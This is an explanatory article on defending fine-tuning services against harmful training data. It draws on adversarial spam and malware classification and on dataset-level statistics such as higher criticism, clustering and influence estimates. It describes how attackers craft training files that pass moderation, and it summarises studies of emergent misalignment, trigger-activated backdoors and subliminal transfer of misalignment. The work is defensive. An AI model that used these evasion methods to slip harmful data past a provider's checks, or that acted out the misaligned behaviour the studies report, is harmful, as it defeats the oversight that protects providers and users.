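The effect of an example also depends on the rest of the file. In the 2023 experiments, the same harmful examples did less damage when the file also contained safe ones. A classifier that scores each example separately would give the harmful ones the same scores in both files. To fully predict the result, a rule for combining those scores must also account for how the examples interact.

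A more capable model reading the data can find some of what a classifier misses. When Egler and colleagues gave an auditing agent access to the training data but no way to query the fine-tuned model, it detected 23.1% of the malicious runs at a false positive rate of 1%. The agent could compare examples, which a moderation classifier can't do. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. Current models might do better, but they would still have to infer the effect of training from the text alone.

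### Crude and careless uploads

Checking each example is still worthwhile. The crudest attack in the 2023 experiments used ten openly harmful examples, and a good judge would have stopped it. Without such a check, anyone who could copy a few harmful answers into a text file could remove most of a model's refusals.

The check also helps well-meaning customers, because a classifier can find abuse or threats in old customer messages before the model is trained on them. Ayala received an error message meant to list sample line numbers for each type of harm, the kind of detail a customer needs to fix a file. Because the check comes before training, the provider doesn't use computing time on a file it will reject.

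It isn't publicly known how many malicious customers are careless enough for classifying each example on its own to stop them. The history of spam suggests there could be many. Wittel and Wu observed in 2004 that spammers' attacks were generally simple, and that most did not seriously challenge the statistics behind the filters.

A more careful attacker has to find or design data that passes, which takes time and some knowledge of the classifier. Graham expected that evading filters would also make spam less effective. If spammers had to replace their sales pitches with bland messages, fewer people would respond, and some spammers would go out of business. But in the 2023 experiments, the ten examples designed to pass moderation did nearly as much damage to GPT-3.5 Turbo as the ten openly harmful ones.

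## What an adversary can change without losing the effect

Graham expected that spammers would have to weaken their sales pitches to get past a filter. Since 2004, researchers have developed that idea into a theory that measures how much each change to a message hurts the spammer and predicts when the change is still worthwhile. The theory also covers how much an attacker can learn by trial and error, and what a filter's owner gains by planning for the attacker's response. Most of this work concerns spam and malware. How far it applies to fine-tuning depends on what a harmful training file has to keep to remain harmful.

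### The price of a disguise

Suppose a filter looks for *n* features in a message, such as particular words. Let $x_i$ be 1 if the message has feature *i* and 0 if it does not. A linear filter gives each feature a weight $w_i$ and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold *T*:

$$s(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i > T$$

The spammer starts with *x*, the message that would sell the most, and may send an altered version $x'$ instead. If changing feature *i* costs $c_i$ in lost sales or extra work, the whole alteration costs

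$$W(x, x') = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,|x_i - x'_i|$$

The spammer wants the altered message $x'$ with the lowest $W(x, x')$ among those that score no higher than *T*. If getting a message through is worth *B*, the spammer gains from sending the altered version only when $W(x, x') < B$.

Take an advertisement that contains a link to a shop (weight 3.0) and the word "free" (weight 2.0). Its score is 5.0 and the threshold is 2.0, so the spammer has to lower the score by at least 3.0. Four changes are available:

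| Change | Lowers the score by | Costs the spammer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the link | 3.0 | 12 |
| Remove "free" | 2.0 | 4 |
| Add "meeting" | 1.5 | 1 |
| Add "attached" | 0.8 | 1 |

The spammer loses little by adding the two words, but this lowers the score by only 2.3, which is not enough. Adding "meeting" and removing "free" lowers the score by 3.5, which is enough, and the spammer loses 5, the least of any combination that works. Removing the link would be enough by itself, but the spammer would lose 12 because readers could no longer click through to the shop. If a delivered message is worth 8, the spammer adds "meeting", removes "free" and gains 3.

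The filter's owner could lower the threshold to 0.5. The three cheapest changes together would then not quite be enough to get the message past the filter, so the spammer would have to remove the link. That would raise the cost to 13, more than the message is worth. Alternatively, the owner could keep the threshold at 2.0 and have the filter ignore "meeting" and "attached". Removing "free" would then not be enough, and the spammer would again have to remove the link, at a cost of 12.

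Both of the stricter filters block some honest senders' messages. For example, they block a colleague's message with a link and the word "meeting", which the original filter delivers because it scores only 1.5.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) sets out this calculation for naive Bayes spam filters. Finding the combination of changes that takes the least effort to make is a form of the knapsack problem, which can take impractically long to solve exactly. But the paper's program found a close approximation in about half a second per email in the slowest of three tests, so a filter's owner can't count on the calculation being too hard for spammers.

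### A filter that expects the disguise

Dalvi and colleagues then let the filter respond. For each incoming message, their filter works out which spam messages a spammer would have turned into exactly this one, and adds up how common they are. If $A(x)$ is the version that the spammer sends in place of *x*, the filter replaces the usual estimate of how often $x'$ occurs in spam with

$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'} P(x \mid \text{spam})$$

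In the example, suppose that spam and legitimate mail arrive in equal amounts, and that the score is the natural logarithm of how many times as common a message is in spam as in legitimate mail. With a threshold of 2.0, the filter blocks anything more than 7.4 times as common in spam. Out of 100,000 messages of each kind, 45 spam messages and 10 legitimate ones have a link and the word "meeting" but not "free". Such messages are only 4.5 times as common in spam, so an ordinary filter delivers them.

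The original advertisement accounts for another 890 spam messages. Once the spammer disguises all of these, 935 spam messages have the innocent-looking form, and the ratio rises to 93.5. The new filter blocks them, along with the 10 legitimate messages that look the same.

Dalvi and colleagues tested both kinds of filter on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The simulated spammer gained 20 points for each delivered spam and lost 1 point for each word added or replaced. In one test, the penalty was based on characters instead of words.

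| What the spammer could do | Spam missed by ordinary naive Bayes | Spam missed by the new filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 of 481 | not tested |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The new filter did this without blocking more legitimate mail. It wrongly blocked no messages in the two tests with added text and one in the synonym test, while the ordinary filter wrongly blocked two in each. Dalvi and colleagues explain that when a spammer disguises all their spam, none of it arrives in its original form, so the filter can deliver some messages that would otherwise look suspicious.

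These are best-case results for the filter, because the simulated spammer made exactly the changes the filter was built to handle, and each side knew the other's costs.

Dalvi and colleagues let a spammer and a filter repeatedly adapt to each other, and the spammer's choice of added words never settled. The spammer added the most innocent-looking words until the filter learned that they were common in spam. The spammer then dropped them until they looked innocent again, and went back to using them. The filter's performance alternated between two levels, but it beat ordinary naive Bayes in every round.

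### Finding a way past by trial and error

Spammers rarely know a filter's weights. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied what an attacker could achieve just by submitting messages and seeing which ones the filter blocked. They count an attack as successful if it finds an undetected message whose disadvantage to the attacker is at most a fixed multiple of the smallest disadvantage of any undetected message. The number of submissions must also grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of features.

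Such an attack always exists against a linear filter whose features can take any value. It changes only the feature that lowers the score most relative to its cost, which in the example is the word "meeting". If the filter counted every repetition of a word, the spammer could add "meeting" twice, at a cost of 2 instead of 5.

Many filters check only which words are present in a message. Lowd and Meek proved that determining whether a given word can ever affect such a filter's decision is NP-complete, so a method that is fast in every case is unlikely to exist. Evading the filter is easier, because an attacker can find an undetected message with at most twice the minimum number of changes if all changes count equally.

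Some filters are harder to search. If a filter accepted only two particular messages, an attacker who knew one of them could find the other only by luck or by trying a huge number of possibilities. A provider could make its filter harder to search by accepting only a few narrow kinds of training file, but it would probably turn away many of its customers' projects.

Lowd and Meek tried their attack on the two filters from their study of good-word attacks, naive Bayes and maxent, both trained on Hotmail messages. With a list of 23,000 English words, the attacker typically had to change 23 words to get past naive Bayes and 10 to get past maxent. The median number of queries was 261,000 for naive Bayes and 119,000 for maxent. Using a list of the 1,000 most common words reduced these to about 25,000 and 10,000, but the attacker had to change a few more words.

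More than half the time, the attack's result was within 17% of the minimum cost. But in 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maxent, the attack failed at the start because it never found a word whose presence changed the classification.

An attacker would struggle to make this many attempts on a fine-tuning service. If each took 20 minutes, about as long as a short training job, 10,000 attempts in a row would take 139 days. But a rejected file may fail sooner, and an attacker who can practise on a similar classifier elsewhere needs fewer attempts on the real one.

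*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory beyond linear filters. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside the set. A linear filter splits all possible inputs into two convex sets, the accepted and the flagged. Some anomaly detectors accept anything close enough to normal behaviour and flag the rest, so only the accepted set is convex.

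Nelson and colleagues proved that an efficient attack exists if either the flagged set or the accepted set is convex, as long as costs add up feature by feature, as they do in *W*. Suppose the flagged set is convex, there are 100 features, and the attacker initially knows the lowest cost only to within a factor of 100. The paper's basic method then finds an undetected input within 10% of the lowest cost in at most 1,200 queries. If the accepted set is convex instead, the attack is much slower, but the number of queries grows roughly with the fifth power of the number of features, not exponentially.

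The number of queries an attacker needs depends heavily on how costs combine. Suppose cost is instead the straight-line distance between the original input and the altered one, so that many small changes together cost less than one large change. If the flagged set is convex, getting within 10% of the minimum cost with 100 features can take at least $10^{37}$ queries. When the costs of individual changes are simply added, the attacker only has to test changes to one feature at a time, because if all of those fail at a given cost, every mixture of them fails too. With straight-line distance, the attacker has to test mixtures as well, and there are far too many to try.

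This protects a filter only from attackers who need to keep their changes close to the smallest that would evade it. With the same 100 features, an attacker who can accept a change slightly more than ten times that minimum can go back to changing one feature at a time.

Nelson and colleagues also list obstacles that their theory leaves out. An attacker may not know which features the filter uses, and the filter's answers may be noisy or incomplete. Each query must also be a real email or file, and it can be hard to write one with exactly the desired features. This last obstacle is serious for a neural moderation classifier, because its features are long lists of numbers that no one can edit directly.

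Neural classifiers are generally not convex either, so the guarantees do not cover them, but they can still be attacked. Rosenberg and colleagues describe attacks that need access to a neural network's internal workings, attacks that need its confidence scores, and attacks that need only its final classifications. If a provider tells customers only whether a file passed, attackers are limited to the last kind.

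### Planning for the attacker's reply

A provider's screen is already running when an attacker prepares a file. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, designed spam filters around this order of events. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a choice and the other sees it before responding. The filter's owner goes first and chooses weights *w*. The sender then turns the existing messages *D* into a new set $D'$ at the lowest cost to themselves. If $C_f$ is the owner's cost, $C_s$ the sender's cost and $R(w)$ the set of the sender's best responses, the owner solves

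$$\min_{w}\ \max_{D' \in R(w)} C_f(w, D'), \qquad R(w) = \arg\min_{D'} C_s(w, D')$$

The owner chooses the weights that will work best after the sender has responded to them. If several responses are equally good for the sender, the owner assumes the sender will choose the one that is worst for the owner.

The sender's cost $C_s$ combines the loss from blocked messages with a penalty for moving messages away from their original form. This makes the sender self-interested rather than purely destructive. A spammer wants to make money, and some of the changes that would hurt the filter most would also ruin the advertisement.

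In 2009, Brückner and Scheffer based a filter on a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither side would gain by deviating alone. This suits opponents who choose without seeing each other's move. In the 2011 paper, they point out that this assumption fails if an attacker can test the filter first. Their Stackelberg model instead assumes the attacker knows the filter completely, which is probably too pessimistic for a provider that keeps its thresholds secret.

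They trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest part of an email collection, then tested it on the later messages. These were real mail, so the changes in the spam came from actual spammers rather than from the model. Across four collections, the best Stackelberg filter was significantly better than an ordinary linear filter (a support vector machine) in 69 comparisons and significantly worse in 6. The corresponding counts were 48 and 9 against a version that assumed a purely hostile sender, but only 16 and 14 against the Nash filter.

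The advantage was small on a collection that covered only a few months, where spam had little time to change, and it shrank as the filters received more training data. A large provider with plenty of recent examples might therefore gain less than these results suggest. The Stackelberg filters also took longer to train than ordinary ones.

In a more recent version of the model, Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption that the attacker has a single best response. Their paper, *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, reports that this version detects later spam and fake reviews more accurately than Brückner and Scheffer's.

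### What randomising buys

If a filter always gives the same message the same verdict, an attacker can tailor messages to a fixed rule. In the example, the spammer spends 5 to evade a threshold of 2.0 and 13 to evade the stricter threshold of 0.5. If the filter applies the stricter threshold to a random 40% of messages and the looser one to the rest, the disguise that costs 5 gets through only 60% of the time. It then earns 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 on average, which is less than it costs. The disguise that costs 13 always gets through but earns only 8, so the spammer does better by giving up.

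The filter's owner gets this result while blocking borderline legitimate messages 40% of the time instead of every time. But the calculation assumes the spammer gets only one try. If the spammer can easily resend the same message and the filter makes a new random decision on each copy, at least one of three copies gets through with probability 93.6%, and the low-effort disguise becomes worthwhile again. A provider that randomised its screen would need to give a resubmitted file the same verdict as before.

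Researchers have found similar benefits in more realistic models. Lisý (2014), in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, analysed a network intrusion detector that switches at random between several balances of detection and false alarms. The switching forced a rational attacker to use less efficient attacks and substantially lowered the detector's expected losses. Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, explain that randomising helps because an attacker who is unsure of the filter has to make more changes to get through as often as before. They found that randomised filters balanced detection and false alarms better for spam and PDF malware, even against attacks the filters' designers had not anticipated.

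In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) modelled an attacker who receives a reward $R(v)$ for an attack *v*, minus a fixed penalty if the defender detects it. They concluded that the defender must randomise, by flagging attacks whose reward exceeds a randomly chosen threshold. The defender should therefore give most scrutiny to whatever would benefit an attacker most, rather than whatever looks most unusual. The attacker's best response is to imitate ordinary users, but only in the ways that bring the most reward.

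In Dritsoula and colleagues' model, the attacker keeps the reward even after detection, as the maker of a malicious app might earn money before the app store removes it. A fine-tuning screen differs because the attacker gets nothing if the provider blocks the fine-tuned model before release.

*Randomization matters: How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proved that for any image classifier with fixed verdicts, there is a randomised one that does better. In experiments on a standard set of small photographs, a strong attack still fooled a randomised classifier nearly half the time. Its accuracy on the altered images was about 55%, compared with 42% for adversarial training, the usual method of training on altered images.

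Randomising is not the best policy in every model. According to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017), earlier work on attackers who reverse-engineer a classifier found that the best policy tends to be either to choose between classifiers with equal probability or not to randomise at all. Randomising would also make a provider's verdicts harder to explain, a drawback mostly left out of these models. Customers already complain that OpenAI accepts a dataset one day and rejects it the next.

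### Malware has to keep working

A spammer can reword an advertisement and still be fairly sure readers will understand it. A malware writer has less freedom, because an altered program must still run and do its damage. Rosenberg and colleagues consider this perhaps the main difference between attacking malware detectors and attacking image classifiers. Someone altering a photograph can change any pixel to any colour and still have a valid picture. Changing an arbitrary byte in a program may crash it, and replacing an instruction to write a file with one to read a file changes what the program does.

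The idea of a small change doesn't carry over well either. It isn't obvious what would make two operating-system calls close in the way that two shades of brown are. A program's behavior may also depend on its input, so the attacker has to make sure the altered version works in every situation where it might run.

These constraints have not stopped attackers from evading detectors. In *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007) disguised malicious programs so that even advanced detectors that analysed the meaning of the code failed to recognise them. They concluded that examining code without running it might no longer be enough.

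Later studies turned to detectors that learn from examples. Šrndić and Laskov (2014), in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, attacked PDFrate, an online service that detected malicious PDF files. Even simple attacks substantially reduced its accuracy. The defence tested in the paper worked only when the attack exactly matched the one it was designed for, and the main doubt about Dalvi and colleagues' results is that they may have the same limitation.

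Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, used an automated search to alter 500 malicious PDFs so that detectors would miss them, and checked in a sandbox that each altered file still did its harm. The search found undetected versions of all 500 for both detectors they tested. Once someone has written such a search program, evading a detector takes computing time more than skill.

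Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) studied how altered Android apps can evade malware detectors in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. Changing one feature of a real app usually changes others, so an attacker cannot adjust features one at a time as the theory assumes. They still produced thousands of altered apps, taking a few minutes each on average, and evaded both a leading detector and a version strengthened against evasion.

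*EMBER2024*, a public dataset of more than 3.2 million files that Joyce and colleagues released in 2025, includes a separate set of malicious files that a group of antivirus products initially missed. Researchers can use this set to measure how well a new detector handles evasive malware.

### Features an attacker cannot remove

Malware writers can change a great deal, but not everything. A PDF that attacks the reader's computer by running a script has to contain the script and something that starts it. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2019) use the term "conserved features" for such properties, which an attacker can't remove without losing the harmful effect. The link to the shop in the spam example is almost a conserved feature. The spammer could remove it, but the message would then not be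 worth sending.

Tong and colleagues studied training a detector against a simulated attacker, a common way to strengthen it. The simulated attacker usually changes the detector's list of features directly, without producing a real file. For detectors that examine a PDF's structure, this training gave limited protection against real altered files, but protection improved significantly when the simulated attacker could not change the conserved features.

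The likely reason is that an unrestricted simulation removes features that real malware has to keep. The detector then learns to defend against files that could do no harm, and gives too little weight to the evidence real attackers leave behind. When the conserved features are held fixed, training leads the detector to give that evidence more weight. Detectors trained in this general way also held up against a variety of real attacks, whereas training against one specific attack mostly helped with that attack.

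A conserved feature is useful only if legitimate inputs mostly lack it. Many legitimate PDFs contain scripts and many legitimate emails contain links, so a detector has to combine these features with others. Which features are conserved also depends on the type of attack. A malicious PDF that exploits a flaw in how the PDF viewer displays fonts might not need a script.

### What a harmful training file has to keep

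A spam message or malware program must itself contain some of what the attacker needs, but a training file only has to change the model. If $H(D)$ is the harmful-answer rate of a model trained on file $D$, an attacker who wants a rate of at least $h$ can use any file for which $H(D) \geq h$. A conserved feature would be one that all of these files share and most legitimate files lack.

An adversary can remove harmful wording from fine-tuning data without losing much of the effect. The ten examples designed to pass moderation in the 2023 experiments contained no such wording, and they were almost as effective as openly harmful examples.

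The harm in the data can differ in kind from the harm it produces in the model. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated to code, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

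The effect depended on the user's request as well as the code. When the user in each example asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, training on it did not produce the same broad misalignment. A classifier that judged only the answers could not have distinguished this dataset from the one that caused the misalignment.

Emergent misalignment has limits as an attack. Its strength varied between models, and the fine-tuned GPT-4o still answered most of the selected questions acceptably. Someone who wants help with fraud would probably have little use for a model that occasionally praises tyranny. The data was also harmful, and a tool that checks code for security flaws could have found many of the problems, even if a classifier looking for violence or hate would have missed them.

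*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) found in a stress test on a small research model that, with enough attempts, training data could pass a safety screen and still make the model misaligned.

Data can also pass on a trait that has no visible connection to its content, so a reviewer reading the data would not find the problem. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers alone. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after the researchers had filtered the data.

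Subliminal learning works only if the teacher and the student start from the same model or very closely related ones. When Cloud and colleagues used unrelated models, the effect generally disappeared. An attacker would therefore need a harmful model closely related to the provider's, and someone who already had one would have less reason to train another. Subliminal learning may matter more to providers as an accident, when a customer trains a model on another model's output without knowing that the other model is flawed.

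Every successful attack must still make the trained model behave harmfully, though the harmful behaviour need not be visible all the time. Betley and colleagues also trained models that were misaligned only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. A tester who did not know the trigger could have questioned such a model at length and found nothing.

Some attacks also leave evidence in the data that is visible only when someone looks at many examples together. One piece of insecure code could be an ordinary programmer's mistake, but 6,000 pieces in the same file are much harder to explain that way.

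## Judging the dataset as a whole

Davies, Winsor and colleagues found in *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025) that checks on single samples cannot by themselves stop the misuse of fine-tuning. Dataset-level detection can find some of what those checks miss. The amount it finds depends on the size of the upload, the share that is harmful, and how much honest customers' datasets vary.

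### What an average can reveal

Suppose a classifier scores how suspicious each training example looks, on a scale where legitimate examples average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. An example that scores 2 would not stand out, because about one legitimate example in 44 scores at least that high. A legitimate file of 10,000 examples contains about 230 of them.

The average score of a whole file varies far less, because high and low scores cancel out. If the scores are independent, the average of *n* examples has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.01 for a file of 10,000. If a share *e* of the examples is harmful and each of these scores *d* standard deviations too high, the file's average rises by *e* times *d*. If 1% of the examples in a file of 10,000 score 2 standard deviations too high, the average rises by 0.02, which is twice its standard deviation.

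This calculation treats all legitimate datasets as having the same underlying average, which they don't. A hospital's questions about overdoses will look more alarming than a publisher's recipes, however many of each the provider reads. If legitimate datasets' averages vary with a standard deviation of *t*, the strength of the signal is

$$z = \frac{e\,d}{\sqrt{t^2 + 1/n}}$$

The table gives *z* for files in which 1% of the examples score 2 too high.

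| Examples in the file | Legitimate averages identical (*t* = 0) | Slightly different (*t* = 0.02) | More different (*t* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

If the provider flags every file whose average is at least two standard deviations above normal, it wrongly flags about 2.3% of legitimate files. It catches half the contaminated files when *z* is 2.0, but only 3.6% of them when *z* is 0.2, which is hardly better than flagging files at random.

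Variation among honest customers' datasets can therefore limit detection more than sample size does. With *t* at 0.1, making a file a hundred times as large improves detection almost not at all. Real datasets vary a great deal, as Egler and colleagues saw when OpenAI's moderation endpoint flagged much of the legitimate HelpSteer data.

A provider can reduce *t* by comparing each file with others of its kind, such as one shop's customer messages with other shops'. This resembles Graham's advice to give each user a separate spam filter. The provider needs enough similar files to establish what is normal, and an adversary can choose which kind of customer to imitate.

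### When very few examples are harmful

Averaging the scores works badly when harmful examples are rare. In a file of 10,000 examples, 20 harmful ones that each score 3 too high raise the average by only 0.006, so *z* is 0.6 even if all legitimate datasets have the same average. Counting the highest scores works much better. A legitimate file of this size should have two or three scores above 3.5, while the contaminated one should have eight or nine. Only about three legitimate files in a thousand would have eight or more.

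The provider doesn't know in advance how high the harmful examples will score, so it doesn't know where to put the cut-off. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, analysed a statistic that tries many cut-offs. If $F(\alpha)$ is the fraction of scores so high that a legitimate example would reach them with probability $\alpha$ or less, the statistic is

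$$HC = \max_{0<\alpha\le\alpha_0} \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\big(F(\alpha)-\alpha\big)}{\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}}$$

where $\alpha_0$ limits the search to high scores. At each cut-off, it compares the number of high scores with the number that chance would produce, and it keeps the largest discrepancy. The name "higher criticism" comes from the statistician John Tukey. He told his students about a young psychologist who was proud of 11 significant results from 250 tests, until a senior colleague pointed out that chance alone would produce 12.5.

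Donoho and Jin built on earlier results by Ingster, who had found a sharp boundary between contamination that is detectable and contamination that is not. Let *k* of the *n* scores be shifted upwards by $\mu$. As *n* grows, the best possible test makes almost no errors if $\mu$ is above the boundary, and does no better than guessing if $\mu$ is below it. Higher criticism succeeds everywhere above the boundary, without needing to know *k* or $\mu$. When *k* is between $n^{1/4}$ and $\sqrt{n}$, the boundary can be written as

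$$\mu = \sqrt{\ln(n/k^2)}$$

For 20 harmful examples in 10,000, this is $\sqrt{\ln 25}$, or about 1.8 standard deviations. A single harmful example would have to score about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, or 4.3, to stand out, because the highest of 10,000 legitimate scores could come close to that by chance.

Most of the difference between 1.8 and 4.3 comes from having 20 harmful examples instead of one. At least one of the 20 will probably score well above the others by chance, so in theory even a test of only the highest score needs a shift of just about 1.84. Higher criticism has a larger advantage when there are more harmful examples and each is less extreme. With 100 harmful examples in the same file, a test of the highest score would need a shift of about 1.26, while the theoretical boundary falls to zero.

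These results describe what happens as *n* grows without limit, and a file of 10,000 is far from that. At a shift of 1.8, the most informative cut-off is, in theory, 3.6. On average, a legitimate file has 1.6 scores above this cut-off and a contaminated one has 2.3, so a provider could not reliably tell them apart. Donoho and Jin warn that the sample sizes needed near the boundary can be enormous. In one case they calculated, the signal from ten billion observations was still weaker than the values that chance typically produces.

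The theory also assumes that the scores are independent and that their distribution in legitimate data is known. Neither assumption is likely to be true of a customer's file. Someone who writes 10,000 examples from a handful of templates has far fewer than 10,000 independent ones, and an honest dataset may contain more unusual examples than most.

A provider could be confident that a file is contaminated and still be unable to tell an honest customer which lines to remove. In the case with a shift of 3, two or three legitimate examples score above the cut-off, and about 14 of the 20 harmful examples score below it.

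### Bulk mail, batches and templates

Spammers send similar messages to huge numbers of people, and filters have long used this repetition as evidence of spam. Rhyolite Software's *Distributed Checksum Clearinghouses* describes a network, in use since the winter of 2000–2001, that counts copies of messages across many organisations. A mail server computes checksums, short codes derived from a message's content, and sends them to the network. The network returns the number of recipients reported so far for mail with the same checksums. Because spammers personalise their messages, the main checksums are "fuzzy", meaning they ignore details that commonly vary between copies. Rhyolite has changed them several times as spam has evolved.

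The network had more than 250 servers in mid-2006 and counted over 300 million messages each weekday, according to a software package description, *dcc 1.3.92 i486 54.1*. Rhyolite Software's *Distributed Checksum Clearinghouse Graphs* shows that it still had about 200 servers in August 2026. The network treats mail as bulk once the count exceeds ten. Rhyolite gives an example in which the network detects 88% of spam, but that figure depends on an assumption about how much mail is spam, so it doesn't measure accuracy.

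A high count shows only that a message is bulk mail, which includes newsletters as well as spam, so each organisation has to keep a list of the newsletters its users want. A fine-tuning provider that counted repeated examples would have the same problem with public datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly, because many honest customers may upload them.

Haider, Brefeld and Scheffer (2007), in *Supervised Clustering of Streaming Data for Email Batch Detection*, grouped messages that senders had generated from the same template. Their program compared each new message with recent ones on 47 features, such as similarity of wording and whether the sender was the same. It then added the message to the most similar group or started a new one. The test collection had 2,000 spam messages, 500 ordinary emails and 500 newsletters. Sorting these by hand produced 136 batches, averaging 17.7 messages each, and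 598 single messages.

Haider and colleagues then classified each batch as a unit, using the combined word counts of its messages and features such as the batch's size. They measured error as the probability that a filter ranks a random legitimate message as more suspicious than a random spam message. Using the batches reduced this error by 41.4%, and a perfect grouping would have reduced it by 43.8%. The improvement is more impressive because the filter was already very accurate without the batches. In a follow-up, *Bayesian Clustering for Email Campaign Detection*, Haider and Scheffer (2009) clustered mail from spam traps, which are addresses that receive only spam, aiming to contain whole campaigns.

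The most precise of these methods reconstructs the spammer's template. By 2010, most spam came from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. *Botnet Judo* (Pitsillidis, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) ran the botnets' own software in a contained environment and collected the messages it tried to send. A program then found the text that appeared in every message and worked out whether each gap between those passages was filled from a fixed list of phrases or with random characters. The resulting pattern matched almost everything the template could produce.

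In the most realistic test, Pitsillidis and colleagues learned patterns from one infected computer's spam and tested them on spam from other computers in the same botnet. With 100 messages to learn each pattern and no delay in classifying new mail, the patterns missed between 0.13% and 1.13% of the spam, depending on the botnet. They matched none of about a million legitimate messages. By comparison, an ordinary Bayesian filter trained on general spam gave 96% of 5,180 messages from another botnet a score of zero.

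The number of messages needed varied with the type of spam. Pitsillidis and colleagues generated spam from real templates used by a botnet called Storm, and the table shows how much of it the patterns missed on average.

| Messages available to learn from | Spam with links | Short stock-market spam without links |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.16% missed | 62.13% missed |
| 50 | 0.06% | 57.25% |
| 100 | 0% | 45.04% |
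| 500 | under 0.01% | 18.21% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0.21% |

(For stock-market spam, most of the misses at smaller sizes came from templates for which the program could not produce a safe pattern at all.)

These methods have two advantages that are harder to get in fine-tuning. Pitsillidis and colleagues knew that everything they collected was spam, while a provider receives malicious and legitimate files through the same channel. Spammers also need to send many messages, and in an earlier study the same group saw almost 350 million from nine templates in one campaign. Someone who wants a harmful model needs only one upload to succeed, so there may be little repetition across uploads to detect, although there is more when an adversary keeps revising and resubmitting the same file.

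### Clustering and influence estimates

Within a single file, a provider can convert each example into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then group the examples that are close together. A tight group of odd examples can be suspicious even if each one would pass alone. Anomaly detectors use the same kind of representation to flag examples that are far from the rest.

Both approaches depend on the harmful examples being different from the others. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors on data that included examples planted to extract proprietary information. It ran each detector on the instructions, the responses and the two combined, and also asked a language model to judge the quality of every example. Most of these configurations found none of the planted examples, which looked like ordinary material on the right subject. This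 was one kind of attack, and an anomaly detector might do better against cruder ones. But if a whole file is malicious, no example in it differs from the rest, and the provider has to compare the file with other customers' files.

Influence estimates try to predict what an example will do to the model, whatever it looks like. Let $\ell(z)$ be the training loss on example *z*, which is low when the model is likely to give the answer in *z*. Training on *z* moves the model's weights a small step in the direction that lowers $\ell(z)$ fastest. If the same step also lowers the loss on a known harmful answer $z'$, the model becomes more likely to give that answer. To a first approximation, the size of this effect is proportional to

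$$I(z, z') = \nabla_\theta\,\ell(z)\cdot\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z')$$

where $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes with each weight. A provider can add up these values over a file to estimate how far training would push the model towards harmful answers. An example with no harmful wording can still have a high value, so the method addresses the main weakness of a moderation classifier.

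Results from 2025 are encouraging but narrow. *DATE-LM* (2025), a set of tests for such methods, compared influence estimates with WildGuard, a safety classifier. It removed the 30 examples that each ranked as most unsafe, then retrained the model. It reports that removing the examples chosen by influence made the model safer in one of the settings tested. However, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) found that the plain method often works poorly when the unsafe answers are long. The paper proposes using a small set of training examples already known to be unsafe as the target. A provider could collect some from attacks it has caught, but they might not resemble the next attack.

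*Follow the Gradient* (2026), which traces losses of safety back to the training data, cites two related filters. DataShield looks for examples that weaken safeguards in otherwise harmless data, and GradSentry uses gradients to find backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger switches on. Backdoors are especially hard to find with influence estimates, because the provider has to choose which harmful answers to test against and may not think of the right trigger.

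### Summaries and comparisons across uploads

A language model can also read a file and summarise what the data seems to teach. The summary could reveal that the data doesn't match the customer's stated purpose, which no score for a single example would show. Auditing agents do something similar as part of a wider investigation.

Reading only a sample saves money but can miss rare contamination. If 1% of a large file is harmful, a random sample of 100 examples will contain no harmful ones 37% of the time. If only 20 examples in 10,000 are harmful, that rises to 82%. The provider could instead have the model summarise the file in sections and then compare the summaries, but a summary of hundreds of examples can easily leave out a few strange ones.

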